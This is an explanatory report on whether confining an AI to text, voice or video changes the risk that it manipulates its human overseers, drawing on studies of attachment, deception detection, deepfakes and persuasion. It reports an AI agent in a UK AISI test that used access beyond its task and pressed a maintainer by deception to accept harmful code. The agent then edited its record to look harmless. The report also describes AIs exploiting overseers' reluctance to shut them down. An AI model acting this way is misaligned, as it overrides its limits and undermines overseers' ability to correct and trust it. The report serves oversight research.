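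A comparison of two ChatGPT voice modes also suggests that a richer voice doesn't cause the emotional cues. The cues were slightly more common in the older mode, which converted speech to text and then read out a written reply, than in the newer, richer mode, which processed speech directly. But the newer mode had only recently launched, and people may not have been used to it.

The trial may also understate the effect of voice on people who like it. Participants couldn't choose the AI's voice, and many had to discuss an assigned topic, whereas people normally have emotional conversations by choice.

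Phang and colleagues tracked people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the newer voice mode on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of its users. Classifiers found every kind of emotional cue more often in the heavy users' conversations, and some kinds more than twice as often. The classifiers worked from transcripts, so they would have missed any emotion expressed only through tone.

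In a survey with 4,076 responses, the differences were smaller. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. Everyone in both groups used voice, so the survey compares amounts of use, not channels.

Most heavy users rarely showed any given cue. Among about 6,000 who mainly used English, the top tenth accounted for much of the emotional use, and a few showed a particular cue in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the cues stayed level or became rarer for most users but became more common for a few. The same could happen in a team of overseers, and the one person who was becoming attached would then be missed in an average for the whole team.

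Even if lonely people are more likely to use chatbots, using them could still cause harm. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonely people may seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may make them lonelier over time. If so, heavy users are lonelier than other people at the start, and the gap then widens.

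### An AI that tries to be a friend

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how an AI treats people but not the channel. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used Llama 3.1 70B, which produces only text. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding the vector made the model warmer, so it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the person, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

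In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of an AI, from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the AI could use their earlier conversations. The table shows the effects of style and topic in points on scales from 0 to 100.

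| Outcome | Warm AI compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Reliance matters most for an overseer because it includes acting on the AI's advice. The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the AI's style did, and the topic's effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. An organisation could therefore reduce reliance by keeping personal conversations out of the channel its overseers use for work.

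A warm AI also made people 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, the warm AI became less enjoyable. People found it 11 points more engaging than the cold one at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues describe this as continuing to want something while liking it less.

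People's behaviour gave some support to these ratings. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. This was about twice the rate among people in a separate study who had talked to it only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers call this pattern a sign of dependency forming, but the 23% isn't a rate of addiction, because the method placed every participant in one of four categories. The comparison between groups is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a warm AI instead of a cold one.

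People became most attached to a moderately warm AI, because the warmest version put them off. On the researchers' scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), attachment peaked at 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28. An overseer may therefore already be working with an AI whose warmth is fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment.

These results are compatible with the finding that ChatGPT's engaging voice didn't significantly increase dependence. Kirk and colleagues tested a wider range of styles on about twice as many people. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 6-point increase in sadness was about *d* = 0.2, an effect the ChatGPT trial could easily have missed.

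Turning off an AI's voice would not remove this source of attachment, because the warmth was in the wording. Telling the AI to write impersonally would address it more directly, apparently with little downside. People rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3), and they found the cold ones more engaging as the month went on.

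Text is also enough for companionship between people. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had 296 new university students text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen first-year student or write a short journal entry for two weeks. Texting the other student brought psychological benefits that texting the chatbot did not. Both the student and the chatbot were limited to the social cues that text can carry, so the advantage must have come from what the student wrote or from the student being human.

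### Whether attached people are easier to manipulate

Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute suggests in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that attachment could lead to manipulation if an AI used its rapport with someone, or what it had learned about them, to persuade them more effectively. This is an illustration, not an experimental result. Neither of the four-week trials tested whether an AI could get attached people to accept a harmful request.

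The effect on reliance comes closest to evidence of manipulation. People who relied on the AI more were more inclined to act on its advice, but taking good advice isn't being manipulated. The AI's style also had only a small effect on reliance, which was barely statistically significant. In the revised ChatGPT paper, people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, but we can't tell whether trust led to dependence or the other way round.

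The evidence from human persuaders is mixed. Texts from friends seemed to work better than texts from strangers, but canvassers whom people liked more were no more persuasive.

Attachment could also weaken oversight without any persuasion. An overseer may have to shut an AI down, report a fault that will lead to its replacement, or recommend retraining it. Someone who would miss the AI has a reason to delay, and the AI could take advantage of that by mentioning in a short text message that this may be their last conversation.

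Beliefs about the AI's inner life could have a similar effect. After a month, people who had used a warm AI believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious and have feelings, scoring 4.9 points higher than people who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no significant effect on this belief. Whether or not the belief is true, an untrustworthy AI could appeal to it when an overseer is deciding whether to switch the AI off.

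Staff could become either more or less attached to the AI than the people in these trials. They mostly discuss work, which is closer to the policy conversations than to the emotional ones. But they may spend hours a day with the AI, and it can really help them with their work, so they may come to trust it for good reasons and then check it less.

Heyselaar's novelty explanation implies that the risk should fade with experience. The warm AI did lose much of its appeal over the month, but sadness at parting increased. An overseer who no longer finds the AI charming could therefore still be reluctant to lose it.

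Moving overseers to a different AI every few weeks would give attachment less time to grow. But they would also be less likely to notice changes in an AI's behaviour, because they would know each AI less well. Deleting the AI's memory of past conversations is a less promising way to reduce attachment, since memory had little effect on most outcomes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Even without memory, people felt that the warm AI adapted to them more than the cold one did. Deleting memory would still deprive the AI of personal details it could use in an argument.

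Researchers could test the link between attachment and manipulation by adding one step to a trial like this. On the last day, the AI would recommend approving a piece of work with an error that participants could find, and the researchers would count how many approved it. If 30% of people approved it after a month of texting with a cold AI, detecting a rise to 40% with a warm AI would take about 360 people in each group, by Lehr's rule. Two more groups using the same two AIs by voice would show whether voice adds to the effect.

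## Whether people detect deceit better in text, audio or video

An overseer who has grown fond of an AI may still catch it in a lie. Limiting the AI to text could make this easier, because no reassuring voice distracts from the claims, or harder, because the overseer loses tone and expression, which might have revealed the lie. Research on lies between people finds little difference in how well people detect them in text and speech. Voices and faces help people recognise fabricated recordings, but only as long as the fakes have flaws that people can hear or see.

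### Lies told by people

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 papers in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

In the 50 studies in which researchers varied the channel, people did worst with silent video, by *d* = 0.28 compared with transcripts, 0.37 with audio and 0.44 with video that had sound. Accuracy did not differ significantly among transcripts, audio and video with sound. The advantage of video with sound over audio was only 0.06, with a margin of error about as large. Fewer studies included transcripts, so they could have missed a modest difference between text and speech. On an LSE blog, researchers describe the same pattern among Americans, Indians and Spaniards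 who judged 32 recorded statements.

That result suggests that the few useful clues are in the words and the voice, though nobody would limit an AI to silent video. Bond and DePaulo think that people who see only a silent face rely on a stereotype that liars look tormented. In silent videos, people judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 47% when they did. An avatar doesn't get nervous, so people who look for this stereotype will tend to judge it honest.

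The channel affected trust more clearly than accuracy. People judged transcripts less truthful than video with sound (*d* = 0.32, from five comparisons), which fits the finding by Wittenberg and colleagues that video makes people more likely to believe an event happened. An overseer who reads text may therefore accept fewer lies but also reject more honest reports, without getting better at telling them apart.

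People who had already seen or heard a speaker were right about whether the speaker was lying 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not, but they were also more inclined to believe the speaker. An overseer who works with the same AI every day might show both effects.

A famous public test seems to contradict the finding that channels hardly differ. In *The MegaLab truth test* (Wiseman, 1995), the broadcaster Sir Robin Day gave two interviews about his favourite film and lied in one. The British public could watch the interviews on television, hear them on the radio or read them in a newspaper, and then phone in to say which was the lie. According to Watts, in *'Politicians lie better on television'*, 73% of radio listeners identified the lie, compared with 64% of readers and 52% of viewers.

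Watts reports 87,000 calls from television viewers alone, while the University of Hertfordshire's *Mass participation experiments and public engagement* gives a total of over 40,000 participants. Either number makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the test used one speaker and one lie. If Sir Robin's voice happened to reveal the lie that day, radio listeners would have done best even if voices are usually uninformative. The three audiences also differed, and people chose whether to call. Bond and DePaulo's averages are a better guide because they cover thousands of speakers.

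### Fabricated speeches

An AI could also deceive an overseer with false evidence, such as a fake recording of a manager approving a release. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 2,215 participants tried to tell real short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden from fake ones.

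An actor voiced the fakes in the first experiment, and a later one used synthetic voices. In another experiment with synthetic voices, the researchers never mentioned fakes. They asked people what came to mind and counted how many expressed suspicion.

| Format | Correct, actor's voice | Correct, synthetic voice | Fakes suspected without prompting | Real speeches suspected without prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
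| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% | 6% |

Readers did little better than guessing, because they could only judge whether the words sounded like something the politician would say. Sound and pictures helped, but audio's advantage over the transcript fell from 24 points with an actor's voice to 7 with a synthetic one. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of that drop, since only the first told people after each answer whether they were right. Without prompting, people missed about two-thirds of the fake videos and more than nine in ten of the fake transcripts.

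Video could hinder the detection of deceit rather than help it if the pictures are flawless. Groh and colleagues also paired genuine footage with either the politician's own voice or an actor's imitation, in equal numbers. People attributed the voice to an actor in 55% of the audio clips but only 45% of the videos. Seeing real footage made them more willing to believe that the voice was the politician's.

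Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that no channel was clearly more deceptive than the others. In autumn 2020, they showed Americans a newsfeed that could include an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of people who watched it, 44% who heard it and 42% who read it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

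The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Groh and colleagues asked whether people could tell that a speech was fabricated, whereas Barari and colleagues asked whether people believed a scandal, which also depends on their politics. Barari and colleagues also tested only one scandal, which limits their result.

Barari and colleagues also asked people to pick out the fakes from a feed of eight news videos. Only 21% recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about a tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Trump announced his resignation. A forged routine sign-off would probably fool an overseer more easily than a dramatic one.

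### Current synthetic voices and faces

These fakes are now old, and tests of newer ones give very different results. Participants did best in *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), where 31 hearing people judged clips of people talking and were right 88% of the time. They attended in person and explained their judgements, so they probably paid closer attention than most viewers. Many of the fakes were also made by altering an existing recording, which can leave a mismatch between the voice and the mouth.

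*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time about whether a scam call had an AI voice. The calls used just two AI voices and two human ones, so the score may reflect those four voices more than people's general ability to recognize AI voices.

Results for fully generated video fall in between. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans watched silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and classified 62.5% correctly. They also overestimated their rank among other participants by about 13 percentile points. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), accuracy was 60% overall but 43% for clips generated from a written description alone.

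None of these studies tested the same current fakes in text, audio and video. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, but it notes that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone. Most people who spoke to the live avatars studied by Barrington and colleagues recognised them within seconds. Fakes therefore still seem easier to detect in richer formats, though that advantage will shrink as their flaws disappear.

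Software often detects fakes better than people do. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites detectors that correctly identified 87.5 to 97.5% of an older set of clips, while human judges identified 63.3%. In *BabelFake* (2026), people mistook the output of two face-swapping methods for real footage half the time, but detectors still found usable signals. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) concludes that AI-generated voices can sometimes deceive listeners but cannot yet deceive every automatic system. However, Pasternak and colleagues warn that detectors are less accurate on fakes made with new methods and on edited files.

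Spotting a synthetic voice helps an overseer if the AI is impersonating a colleague, but not if the overseer already knows they are talking to an AI. Text gives the least protection against impersonation, because a typed message has no voice or face that could reveal the fake. An organisation that limits its AI to text should therefore confirm people's identities through secure logins, so that overseers don't have to guess who wrote an approval.

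### Why an AI's hesitation may mean nothing

Researchers have examined 158 behaviours as possible signs of lying in people. Most had no link to lying, and the rest were generally weak signs. Even these may not apply to an AI.

A person who is lying may pause because inventing a story takes effort, or sound tense for fear of being caught. Many voice AIs, like ChatGPT's older voice mode, use a separate program to read out the language model's written reply. This speech program has no access to the information the language model had when it wrote the reply. If the model also sends instructions about tone, it can specify a confident one for a false statement as easily as for a true one.

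Delays are just as uninformative. The live avatars studied by Barrington and colleagues took from 0.01 to 36.58 seconds to answer, depending on how long it took to transcribe the person's speech, write a reply and synthesise the voice. An overseer might therefore mistake a ten-second silence for evasion when the cause was a slow server.

Listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study relied heavily on pauses and filler words to decide whether a voice was human. But the researchers had written every "uh" and "um" into a script that both the human and AI speakers read, so the filler words were no help in telling them apart.

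Newer voice models process speech directly, so a single model may produce both the words and the tone. Its tone could then be related to the information it has, but there is no reason to expect this relationship to resemble the one between a person's tone and what they know, and training could remove it.

Fluency may be a bigger problem than false signs of guilt. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). An AI that answers smoothly will rarely seem incompetent, in text or aloud. Limiting it to text probably deprives an overseer of few real clues to deceit, but the AI will still seem competent.

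### What a written record adds

A clearer advantage of text is that someone else can examine it later. A second reader who relies on impressions would add little, though. Suppose two people each catch 47% of lies and wrongly doubt 39% of true statements, as Bond and DePaulo's judges did on average. If their judgements are independent and either can raise an alarm, they will flag

1 − 0.53² = 72% of lies

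1 − 0.61² = 63% of true statements.

The pair catches many more lies than one reader, but only by also doubting most true statements. To do better, the second reader has to compare the AI's claims with other evidence, such as the original test results. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which judges had systematic aids, so their 54% average accuracy doesn't limit what such a check could achieve.

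Barrington and colleagues also tested several programs that distinguish AI from human speakers. On one company's avatars, the best program had an error rate of 8% with the transcript, 23% with the audio and 33% with the video. On another company's avatars, the best transcript program had an error rate of 23%, and two other text programs did no better than chance. Recognising an AI's wording is much easier than recognising a lie, so these results only show that a transcript can be at least as useful to software as a recording.

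A program could instead count manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues shows why that count could mislead. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they didn't, and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

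The frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict the model's influence, so an organisation can't assume that few tactics in a transcript mean the overseer's judgement was unaffected. One well-placed appeal might work better than ten clumsy ones, and if the AI never mentions a failed test, there is no tactic to count. The results also differed between subjects and between the UK, the US and India, so a threshold that works in one setting may fail in another.

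The count is still useful evidence about the AI. If a model keeps trying to make its overseer feel guilty, the organisation has reason to supervise it more closely even if every attempt fails.

### Warnings during a conversation

Software that monitors the conversation as it happens could also warn the overseer before they approve anything. The closest evidence comes from studies of fabricated clips, none of which showed a warning partway through a conversation with an AI. These studies suggest that general warnings make people more suspicious but not much better at telling true from false.

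Pasternak and colleagues cite research in which warnings about manipulated content made people more likely to reject genuine clips but no better at spotting fakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) describes a study in which people detected political fakes only slightly better than chance, even with warnings or incentives. When Groh and colleagues opened their unprompted experiment with an obvious fake, suspicion of real speeches rose by 6.3 percentage points. Suspicion of fake speeches rose by 7.4 points, though that increase was not quite statistically significant.

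Examples and training have had mixed results in helping people detect fakes. Mai, Bray and colleagues found in *Warning* (2023) that listeners spotted 73% of fake speech and improved only slightly after hearing examples. But Groh and colleagues cite an experiment with 94 people in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. Such training teaches people what to look for in a clip, and it might not help them find a false claim in a report that looks honest.

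Labeling the speaker as an AI is a milder kind of warning. It might raise persuasion knowledge, but it did not make text chatbots less persuasive in the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, has agreed to a three-year partnership with the UK government to study whether people can tell that they are talking to an AI voice, and whether believing that they are changes what they do or disclose.

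An overseer could act on a more specific warning. For example, software could compare the AI's summary with the test log and point out two failures that the summary omits. The overseer could then check those two tests without doubting everything else the AI wrote.

Such a warning would have to be accurate, because people tire of false alarms, a problem Bhatti and colleagues mention in connection with scam protection. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of honest messages, an overseer who read 200 honest messages a day would see ten false alarms and might then dismiss a real warning.

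## Cases outside the laboratory

Real cases can show whether a channel was enough to influence someone when money, safety or a job was at stake. But the people involved usually weren't randomly assigned to a channel, as participants in most of the experiments were.

### An AI agent that sought approval in writing

The case that most resembles manipulation of an overseer occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge to solve inside a simulated network, but some used their internet access to target real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*, published that August. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project. The agent needed a human maintainer's approval and tried to get it through deception and pressure, entirely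 in writing. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, not all of them attempts to influence people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. The conditions were unusual because AISI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and in some runs a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

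The incident shows that an AI will sometimes try to manipulate a reviewer by text without anyone telling it to. It is much weaker evidence of how often such attempts work, since even with a 90% success rate, a single attempt would have a 10% chance of failing. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because only human vigilance prevented success.

One person who helped limit the damage was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, which let them check it without relying on the AI's description. After someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a written record protects a reviewer only if the AI can't alter it.

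It is unclear whether the agent believed that it was deceiving real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The AI's beliefs make little difference to the person receiving its messages, but they matter more to anyone who monitors the AI by reading its reasoning, because a false excuse can make a harmful plan look innocent.

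### Lawsuits over text chatbots

Several lawsuits allege that chatbots influenced people to a degree that no experiment could ethically attempt. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, alleging that its chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Seven more lawsuits filed that November alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced users' delusions or encouraged suicide.

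These are allegations, and even complete chat logs couldn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so some would have had a crisis regardless of what it wrote. But if the allegations are broadly right, typed conversation was enough to do serious harm. That would fit the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which an AI's wording alone increased people's attachment.

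The alleged influence also differs from an AI talking an overseer into something. The complaints mostly describe a chatbot going along with a vulnerable person's own thoughts rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The closest parallel in oversight is an AI that keeps agreeing with an overseer who already wants to approve a release.

### A talking AI that collected debts

The evidence about voice is much better, because a Chinese consumer finance company randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI or human callers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* The AI could understand speech and answer simple questions, but it followed a script, and people could easily tell that its voice was synthetic. Both the AI and the human callers warned borrowers about the consequences of not paying and tried to get them to promise to repay.

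The experiment covered borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Half heard only from humans. The other half heard from the AI on days 2 to 5 after the payment was due, and from humans after that. The table shows how much less the AI group had repaid, as a share of the overdue amount and adjusted for the timing of payments.

| Days after the due date | Who was calling the AI-first group | Shortfall, in percentage points |
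|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI | 9 |
| 5 | AI | 12 |
| 10 | Humans | 2 |
| 30 | Humans | 0.8 |
| 360 | Humans | 0.7 |

On the first day of calls, the AI collected about a third less than the humans. Part of that gap arose because humans called more often, rather than because each call was more persuasive. Until April 2022, human callers were also more likely to phone borrowers' relatives and colleagues in the first few days. After the company stopped those early calls, the AI still collected 9.4 points less by day 4.

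The calls suggest that the AI was less effective because people find it easier to let down a machine than a person, even when the machine speaks. In the first call that each borrower answered, people were about as likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI as on a human, but the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI. Borrowers who promised a human were also 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised the AI.

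Four days of AI calls also did the company lasting harm. Borrowers who received them were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next payment. By contrast, when the first human caller was inexperienced, the shortfall mostly disappeared as other callers took over. Choi and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence of a special harm from AI, because even the weaker human callers did much better than the AI.

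The company didn't test typed messages, so the experiment can't show what the AI's voice added. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which calls from bank staff got more late borrowers to pay than letters did, especially when the caller had a likeable voice. In another study they cite, text messages improved repayment only if they named the bank manager who had previously served the borrower. As with reminders to vote, a familiar sender seems to make up for some of text's disadvantage.

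The AI in the experiment is also out of date. It handled late payments from 2021 and 2022 and sorted everything borrowers said into seven categories. One upgrade in autumn 2021 raised repayments over the first five days by 3 percentage points. A current voice model could hold a real conversation. AI now persuades better than human experts in text chats, so the scripted caller's results probably understate what a current model could do by voice.

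Better conversation might not make up for people knowing that they are talking to a machine. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as effectively as proficient human staff, but their success fell by 80% if they began by disclosing that they were AI. Disclosure made no difference to the text chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested on tuition fees. The experiments differed in task and technology as well as channel, so voice may not explain the different results. An overseer always knows that the AI is an AI, so any penalty for disclosure would apply to every request the AI makes.

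### A US rule on AI voices

Lawmakers and regulators have sometimes treated synthetic voices as a special risk. In January 2024, a recorded call commissioned by a political consultant imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. In February, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them.

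This is a form of narrowing by law, but its effect is hard to measure because callers who break the law don't report how many calls they make, and recipients can't always tell that a voice is synthetic. The ruling also applied to the whole country at once, so there are no states without it for comparison. A fall in complaints could equally come from better call blocking or from scammers moving to other channels.

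The ruling doesn't depend on AI voices being more persuasive than text, or even than recordings of people, which the same law already covered. It mainly protects people by letting them refuse the conversation, so it wouldn't keep an AI voice away from an overseer, who has agreed to talk to the AI and has to do so as part of the job.

### A faked video meeting

In early 2024, fraudsters stole about HK$200 million (US$25 million) from the engineering firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong suspected a scam after receiving a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee then joined a video meeting with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, set the doubts aside and made 15 transfers. People planned and ran the fraud, and AI supplied only the faces and voices. The Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared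 the footage in advance.

The same employee doubted a written request and then accepted it after a video meeting. This suggests that video is more convincing, which fits Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that video makes people more likely to believe that an event happened. But the meeting also included several apparent colleagues who seemed to accept the request, and the employee had had time since the message to get used to the idea.

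The case seems to conflict with the experiments by Groh and colleagues, in which people recognised fake speeches better on video than in a transcript. A likely reason is that people look for the kinds of fraud they have heard of. By 2024, many employees knew to distrust an email about a secret payment, but few had heard of a meeting full of fake colleagues.

Arup's loss is strong evidence that fake video can get someone to take a costly action. The deception depended on the employee not knowing that AI was involved, so the case is weak evidence about people who know they are talking to an avatar.

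### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These cases became public because something went badly wrong. Field experiments can also measure the effects of a chatbot when nothing dramatic happens. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that people could type or speak to, and studied 3,160 registered voters in three US states who used it.

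After four weeks of ordinary use, 1,422 of the participants got a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally and at most once per conversation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, 632 of these people were assigned to one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

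| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

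The open conversation was about ten times as effective, although people clearly noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Noticing this may have reduced the chatbot's influence, but the effect was still large. An overseer shouldn't assume that recognising an attempt at persuasion is enough to resist it.

Covert persuasion did so little partly because people rarely encountered it. The chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so. Among those who completed the final survey, the secret instructions increased the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the approximate effect on the people reached:

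0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two. The remaining fivefold difference probably arose because the covert mentions were brief and most people answered the survey days or weeks later. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the survey, the effect on those reached was about 0.14. That figure is less reliable, because people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in the group.

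The effect didn't clearly build up across the weekly surveys either, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to persuade them were no more affected. This is mildly reassuring about an overseer's long exposure to an AI, but even the people with the most exposure averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations over the eight weeks. An AI that reports to an overseer every day could exceed that within a week.

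People who had received covert persuasion were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using the chatbot. A more forceful attempt would be easier to notice. In May 2025, for example, people noticed when the chatbot Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

### Persuading the public and steering one overseer

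Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because companies can't force people into an open argument about politics. Simon likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, once the cost of reaching people is included, a modest saving compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

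This argument is convincing for elections, but it applies poorly to an overseer, who has to read what the AI writes and may decide before any effect fades. The AI also doesn't have to wait for a natural opening, because they are already discussing its request. If it openly argues for approval, this is closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

An AI that hides its aim in routine reports is closer to the covert condition, but it could include its message in every report. It also needs only one success, whereas a campaign has to move many people. Suppose that manipulation raises the chance of approving a harmful request from zero to 1%, and that each request is independent. After 200 such requests, the chance of at least one approval is

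1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

If manipulation raised the chance to 21%, three requests would give the AI slightly better than even odds of at least one approval. These percentages are based on the changes in support for the monthly payment, and nobody knows whether approvals would change by similar amounts.

The calculation also assumes that the AI can keep trying. Each failed attempt gives the organisation a chance to notice, and one discovered lie could end the AI's access. An overseer can also ask a colleague for a second opinion. Managers already cope with advisers who have their own interests, partly because other advisers can contradict them. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether the overseer can check the AI's claims without relying on the AI. If not, even an AI that has a small effect on the public could have a large effect on the overseer.

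### Why incidents can't rank the channels

It is tempting to rank channels by counting incidents or adding up the damage. By number of complaints, text would probably look the most dangerous, while the Arup fraud would make video look the most expensive. Neither comparison takes account of how often people tried each channel and failed. The relevant figure is a rate:

success rate = successful attempts / all attempts.

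Counting successful manipulation attempts can mislead about which channel works better. Suppose 9 of 900 attempts by text succeeded, and 3 of 10 by video. Text would account for three times as many successes, even though each video attempt was 30 times as likely to work. Nobody knows how many attempts are made through either channel, because an employee who ignores a suspicious call rarely reports it and most failed attempts never make the news.

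Investigators will also find fewer cases of manipulation by voice than by text, even if both happen equally often, because text leaves a written record. AISI could reconstruct its incident from records of what the agents did, and families can bring chat logs to court.

The people and AI systems behind these attempts don't choose channels at random. Fraudsters are more likely to go to the trouble of faking a video meeting when a large sum is at stake, which makes video look more damaging than it would be for an ordinary request. The AISI agent contacted people through websites built around writing, so text was the convenient choice but not necessarily the most effective one.
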